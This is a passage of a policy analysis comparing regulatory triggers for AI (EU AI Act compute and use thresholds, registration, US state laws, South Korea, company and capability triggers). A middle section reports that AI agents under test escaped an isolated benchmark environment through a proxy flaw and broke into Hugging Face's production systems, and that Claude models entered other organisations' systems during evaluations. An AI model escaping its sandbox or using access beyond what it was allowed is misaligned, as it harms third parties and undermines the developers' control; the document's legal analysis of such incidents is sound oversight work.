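A provider may be able to avoid the use-based trigger just by changing how it describes its product. If the maker of an office chatbot consistently excludes recruitment from its stated uses, any employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants takes on a provider's duties. The employer's personnel department may not know it has these duties, and the authorities would have to find out that it is using an ordinary office program to rank applicants.

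A maker should not be able to avoid the obligations with a disclaimer that its own advertising contradicts, but someone has to compare the two, and there are far more products to check than there are large AI models. Few companies have enough chips to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could list nearly all of them. Listing every firm that might sell an applicant ranker under another name would be impossible, because a firm can build one on a laptop.

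The amending law of July 2026 gave the provider's description more weight on one point. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets the provider determine whether a component's intended purpose is to protect people or property. On its own, this would let a manufacturer avoid the rules on safety components through careful wording, but the Council's final text keeps the separate test of what happens if the component fails.

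In the same law, Parliament and the Council included a ban that providers cannot avoid with a disclaimer. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. Such a rule would be difficult to apply to high-risk uses. Ranking job applicants is a foreseeable use of almost all chatbots, so their makers would have to meet the recruitment rules or find a reliable way to block that use.

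### Registration of exempted systems

The EU database is meant to show the decisions that providers make themselves under Article 6(3). The Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it and reduced the information required.

The adopted text on EUR-Lex leaves the duty in Article 49(2) unchanged but deletes points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where it was available. The provider must still give its name, the system's intended purpose and the exemption condition it relies on. It must also document its full assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it.

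A trade union could look up a recruitment tool and learn that its provider claimed it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not the provider's reasons. An authority would have to request the full assessment to see them. If the database holds thousands of systems, the deleted summaries of these assessments would have been a quick way to find the doubtful ones. Deleting the summaries saves the provider very little work, because it still has to write the full assessment.

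If an authority has good reason to think that a provider wrongly claimed an exemption, it can evaluate the system and require the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But only providers who accept that their system has a listed use have to register it. A firm that says its CV software is a general filing system, not a recruitment tool, does not register it. This gives the firm a reason to make that argument instead of claiming the exemption, even where claiming the exemption would be more honest.

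### When the duties begin

A high-risk system must meet the requirements by its launch, but its provider has to start work on them earlier, because suitable training data and human oversight cannot be added once the product is finished. This timing works well for the applicant ranker, which cannot reject anyone until an employer starts using it. If the firm tries it on real applicants before launch, separate rules on real-world testing apply.

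A model's provider may have to notify the Commission much earlier. Erben and colleagues set out how its knowledge typically develops:

| Stage | Usual timing | How well the provider can predict the total |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Very uncertain |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Still uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Fairly reliable |
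| Committing chips to the run | Days to 2 weeks before | High confidence |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Known |

Erben and colleagues recommend that the provider notify the Commission when it commits the chips. The Commission can then ask for the planned number of chips, their expected utilisation and the length of the run, which would help it check the final total. Erben and colleagues also mention asking providers to predict the finished model's test results from early ones. Poor predictions would suggest that a provider does not understand the model it is building.

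Early notification depends on a training run having a clear start. If developers move to training models continuously, no single commitment of chips will mark that start. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider instead notify when it commits to a programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set time.

A notification warns the authorities, but it does not make the training or testing safe. In July 2026, a model caused harm during testing.

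### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that stored software packages. The agents then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data, to look for information about the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found no effect on its other customers' models or data.

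Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had connected the test environments to the internet, and the models got in through weak or missing passwords.

Classification by intended use would not have helped prevent the break-in. Nobody intended the models to attack Hugging Face, no use in Annex III covers such an attack, and the harm occurred before anyone sold a product for a listed use. The high-risk duties start later, but they would not have applied even if they had been in force.

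The compute threshold worked better, but not well enough. OpenAI's leading models are almost certainly above it, so the company already had the duties of a systemic-risk provider when the tests took place. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August. Article 55 also requires the kind of testing that went wrong, since a provider has to try out dangerous capabilities to find them. Lawyers disagree on the important question of whether the Act required OpenAI to contain the tests securely.

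### Do the model duties cover testing and internal use?

The argument that the obligations do not apply before a model is placed on the market starts with the AI Act's scope. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(1)(a), under which the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Under Recital 97, the obligations should apply once a provider has placed the model on the market.

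Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents' accidental escape from a laboratory doesn't fit that definition, even though they reached the real world.

There are also good arguments that the Act covers unfinished models. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 can require notification before training ends, which would be odd if the Act covered only finished models. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and expects the provider to manage systemic risk from then on.

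The reference to "development" in Article 55 can be reconciled with Article 2(8) for a model that the provider later releases in the EU. On this reading, the duties become binding when the model goes on the market, but the provider must then be able to show that it dealt with the risks during development. A company that had run dangerous tests carelessly could not show this. However, the Commission could act only after the careless tests had taken place.

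The Hugging Face case may be simpler, because Stan reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, which she calls OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion for testing before a market launch could not apply to it. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a different version from the one it sold, but the Commission regards later versions of a model as part of the same life cycle.

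Purely internal use is harder to cover. A company might use its best model only to write software or run experiments, and never release it. Recital 97 says that model obligations should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Supporters of wider coverage rely on the next sentence, which says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital can help interpret the articles, not override them, and Article 2(1)(a) requires that the model be placed on the market. For a model that never leaves the company in any form, the case against coverage is stronger. This gap is serious because the damage the agents did in July did not depend on their having customers.

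Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could demand information and corrections after an escape, but the rules would not require a company to prevent one, because they would apply only once containment had failed. The statement also fits poorly with the Commission's life-cycle reading, which would allow it to expect precautions from the start of training.

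### The Commission's response and its staff

The Commission first responded publicly on 31 July, when officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told it about their incidents before these became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). A day earlier, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted an association of small technology companies that called Europe's response "silence".

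In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late given Borak's earlier report. It describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, so most of the requests had nothing to do with escaped agents.

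Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, discussed the incidents with the scientific panel on 9 October. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time asking how many incidents there were, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies file incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission could open investigations.

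The AI Office has few resources for doing so. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as significantly underresourced and notes that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models.

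The amending law entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. It also adds to the office's work. When a national authority asks the office to look into a system that the office supervises, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The law gives the office strong powers over these systems, including the right to enter company premises in the EU, copy records and charge companies that break the rules for the cost of the investigation. Because these powers concern AI systems rather than models, the Commission still has to rely mainly on requests for information and its own evaluations of a model to check how much compute a provider used to train it, or how securely the provider ran a test.

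## What other triggers have lawmakers and researchers proposed?

Lawmakers outside the EU have mostly used the same two triggers, training compute and use. But their general compute thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's, and the newest American ones are paired with a condition on the developer's revenue. Some researchers would rather regulate companies by what they spend, or models by what they can do in tests.

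### Compute alone: the American order of 2023

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes the compute threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as the first in force anywhere. It targeted models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts build biological weapons or by escaping human control through deception. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for identifying such models. Until the department did so, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for biological models. Counting integer operations prevented developers from getting below the threshold by doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

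Until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, developers whose models exceeded the threshold had to report to the government, but they did not have to make the models safer or wait for permission to release them. This comes close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. If a harmless model exceeded the threshold, its developer lost only the time it took to write the report.

### Compute plus cost: SB 1047

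In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so more and more companies would exceed the threshold. The legislature then added a requirement that the compute must have cost more than $100 million.

The effect of that condition depends on the price of chips. If a developer rents H100 chips and uses 40% of their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million, so the bill would have applied. At $1 an hour, it costs $70 million, and the bill would have applied only once the developer had used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Falling prices would therefore have raised the compute threshold without any amendment, leaving efficient models further below it.

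The bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model at the compute threshold, this is close to the European Commission's one-third rule. But the Californian figure was fixed, so it would not have risen with the original model's training compute.

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than the federal order did. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that caused such harm by failing in these duties.

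### Newsom's veto and the replies

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that developers needed enforceable safety rules. But he objected to the bill's trigger, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

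He also complained that the bill ignored how people use AI. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also mentioned in the message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, which gave him an economic reason for caution.

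Wiener replied that companies building a powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the idea of regulating use instead. He argued that if a developer builds an unsafe system and lawmakers then restrict its use, nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users, let alone on the system.

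The most detailed defence of the threshold came a month later, in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argues that thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so requiring them for every new model would ruin many start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies. It would also mean paying for thousands of tests on models that obviously pose no such danger. With a compute threshold, only a handful of large developers have to test, and any restrictions depend on the results. The article accepts that compute thresholds are no use against problems such as racial bias or non-consensual sexual images, which need other rules.

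Newsom's two main objections would require opposite changes. Covering small, specialised models would bring in more developers, including the start-ups he wanted to protect, but he also complained that the bill already covered too much by applying to basic functions. His point about deployment also fits the bill poorly, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever its developer meant it to be used, and SB 1047 put its duties on the developer, not on people using the model for everyday tasks. He was right about smaller models, though. The evidence on genome models and persuasion supports him, and the defenders answered only that looking for every such model would cost too much.

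One of the defenders' predictions also now looks wrong. Transformer suggested a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount then expected for GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 would have been below SB 1047's threshold.

### The California report

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds based on the developer, training compute, the model's capabilities and the model's effects after release. The National Law Review gives examples of the last two: benchmark results for capabilities and the number of commercial users for effects.

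The California Frontier AI Working Group advises against triggers based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thinks training compute may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, but would combine it with other measures and keep all thresholds easy to update. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, agreed in its comments that compute combined with other metrics was preferable to a developer-level threshold for now. It added that any numerical threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should plan from the start to change it.

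### Compute plus revenue: California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the compute-cost criterion with one based on the developer's revenue. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
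| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | Safety plan; reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days; above the revenue line, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
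| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two lines | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same two lines | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and yearly independent audits for the larger developers | Applies from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers sell leading models throughout the country. New York's legislature first passed a version of its law that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed a loophole in the compute threshold that the EU's counting rules leave open.

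The laws address catastrophic risks. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model that evades its developer's control.

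The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual audit. The general penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also applies only to these larger developers.

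Revenue is easy to check, and counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from splitting up to stay below the threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory that uses investors' money to build a very capable model and sells nothing would have none of the heavier duties.

Illinois closes one gap in the EU's rules. Its duties begin when someone trains a frontier model, whether or not the model goes on sale, and the framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use. Larger developers must normally send the state a summary of those risks every three months. California also requires regular summaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

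The rules on incidents are weaker. Under the Illinois text, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

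Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only a handful of models today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Starting in 2029, the Illinois emergency agency can recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, but the legislature would have to pass them.

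### Use alone: Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the main American law to follow the EU's use-based approach. It covered high-risk AI systems of any size and required their developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. A judge then suspended enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and without the duty of care.

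Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Its trigger is the use of automated technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists seven areas for such decisions: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

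A program that ranks job applicants is covered, as it is in the EU, but routine scheduling is not. The duties are much lighter. The developer must explain the program's intended uses, limitations and training data to employers. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the program and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain what part the program played. The applicant can then have factual errors corrected and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

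Colorado's law does not cover a chatbot that gives consumers information if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. An employer that set one up to rank job applicants anyway would seemingly count as a deployer and have to notify the applicants. In the EU, the same employer could take on all the duties of a provider.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based laws can be more burdensome than rules on models because they cover many more businesses. Their main example is House Bill 1709, a 2025 Texas proposal that would have required impact assessments and risk plans from everyone in the AI supply chain except small businesses. They say its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed both documents just to post a job advertisement on social media. Colorado's new law avoids that result by excluding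 advertising, but the EU's draft guidelines treat some targeted job advertisements as high-risk.

### Both triggers in one law: South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest counterpart to the EU's law. It classifies an AI system as "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring or loans, and can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies that offer high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results where technically possible and arrange human oversight. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to decide.

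A separate article covers training compute. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. Developers whose systems meet all these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. In the EU, by contrast, crossing the compute threshold is enough for the presumption. The decree's extra conditions exempt large but ordinary models, but they also make it harder for developers to predict whether they are covered. The maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, gives a large company little reason to worry about whether it is covered.

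Chinese scholars proposed another combination in a draft law of March 2024, which Pistillo and colleagues cite. The draft would have covered foundation models that reached a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use, but it gave no figures for those levels.

### Triggers tied to the company

Shortly before Dean Ball joined the White House's science office, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier rules to companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only illustrative. A company that spent $1 billion renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each, and ran them at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations.

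Their main reason is that many risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from theft by a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. A capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge could be combined with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products stay the same after leaving the factory.

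A company-based rule also avoids some awkward definitions. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in anything they are training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between.

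The July break-in supports their case. Lawyers can dispute whether the AI Act covers a test on an unreleased model, but a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests could apply whatever the model's legal status. Spending also includes work that compute rules leave out, since a company pays for recalculated results and abandoned experiments whether or not they count. The Commission's rules exclude both, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that such exclusions could let developers hide much of their work.

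A company could try to split its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because American courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law. Only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so an attempt would be obvious. Disputes are more likely over which expenses count as frontier research, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition depends on the aim of the work.

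Small firms that build dangerous models are the biggest problem for this approach. The rules would not cover EvolutionaryScale's protein models or a persuasive version of Llama 3.1 8B unless a very large company made them. They might also miss an efficient developer of general models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. If only a few such firms built models that could help with biological weapons, lawmakers could write another company-based rule for them. If there were many, strict controls on owning and using models might be the only effective rules, and those would threaten personal liberty. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

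They claim only that the largest developers will always need rules of their own, not that a company trigger is sufficient. That claim is persuasive, and it makes their proposal a supplement to rules on models and uses. They also discuss a compromise in which a company that trains one model with 10^26 operations comes under rules about its whole conduct. California's and Illinois's laws already go partway there, with requirements on security, internal governance and whistleblowers.

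### Triggers tied to tested capability

The most direct trigger would be evidence that a model can do something dangerous. The best-developed examples are AI companies' voluntary frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up entirely new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

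On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers but reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A compute threshold could have placed Astra among the most advanced models, but it could not have identified the cybersecurity danger or shown which abilities to restrict.

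Astra also shows that a developer may not know a model's rating until after the model exists. On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. For more than three weeks before it settled on a rating, the company had to decide how to protect the model. Testing earlier helps only partly, because a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

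The result must also come from a tester that others can trust. OpenAI defines its own levels, runs most of its own tests and decides what follows from them. If a bad result triggered heavy legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look too closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful while the public depends on companies for information about risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for federal rules, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

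The new state laws partly address this by making larger developers publish such frameworks and fining those that don't follow their own. But the developer still sets the capability thresholds. A company that promises little is less likely to break its promises, so the fines may favor companies with vague frameworks. Illinois's auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, but they check whether it has complied with the law, not whether its thresholds are strict enough.

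Government testers would be more independent. The European Commission can already classify models by capability, but it has few testers. A government can also act on capability without publishing a standard. ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers cannot know in advance what would get a model blocked.

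### Scoring the triggers

The table rates each trigger on the problems discussed so far. "Good" always means better for the public or for small developers, so a trigger that is hard to avoid is rated good on avoidance. The ratings are judgements, and some depend on the danger in question. Intended use, for example, is closely linked to unfair hiring but hardly at all to cyberattacks.

It is hardest to judge how long a trigger will stay useful. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on training compute will lose much of their value if developers stop relying on ever larger pre-training runs. Such a shift should affect company spending less, because developers have to pay for chips and researchers whichever methods they use.

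| Trigger | Early measurement | Link to harm | Cost to small developers | Ease of avoidance | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | Good: developers can estimate it before training | Fair: a rough guide to general capability, poor for specialised models | Good: few can afford 10^25 operations, though more can each year | Fair: large runs are hard to hide, but efficient methods stay below the line | Poor: hardware and methods change quickly |
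| Compute plus cost or revenue | Good: both are known or predictable early | Fair: the same guide, with more models left out | Very good: the heaviest duties reach only large companies | Fair: affiliates count, but efficient models still escape | Fair: the money condition offsets cheaper computing |
| Use | Good: a provider normally knows it before launch | Good for decisions about people; poor for misuse | Poor: a program built on a laptop can be covered | Poor: a provider can describe its product differently | Fair: old uses remain relevant, but new ones need amendments |
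| Company spending | Good: budgets come before models | Fair: covers careless conduct, but misses dangerous models from small firms | Very good: almost none would be covered | Good: there are few companies to watch | Good: spending changes more slowly than technology |
| Tested capability | Poor: someone has to train the model first | Good: closest to the danger itself | Poor, unless another trigger limits who must test | Fair: depends on who does the testing | Fair: tests need regular replacement |
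| Number of users | Poor: known only after release | Fair: useful for mass persuasion, poor for a single attacker | Good: small services stay below the line | Fair: downloaded copies are hard to count | Good: the count does not depend on how developers train |
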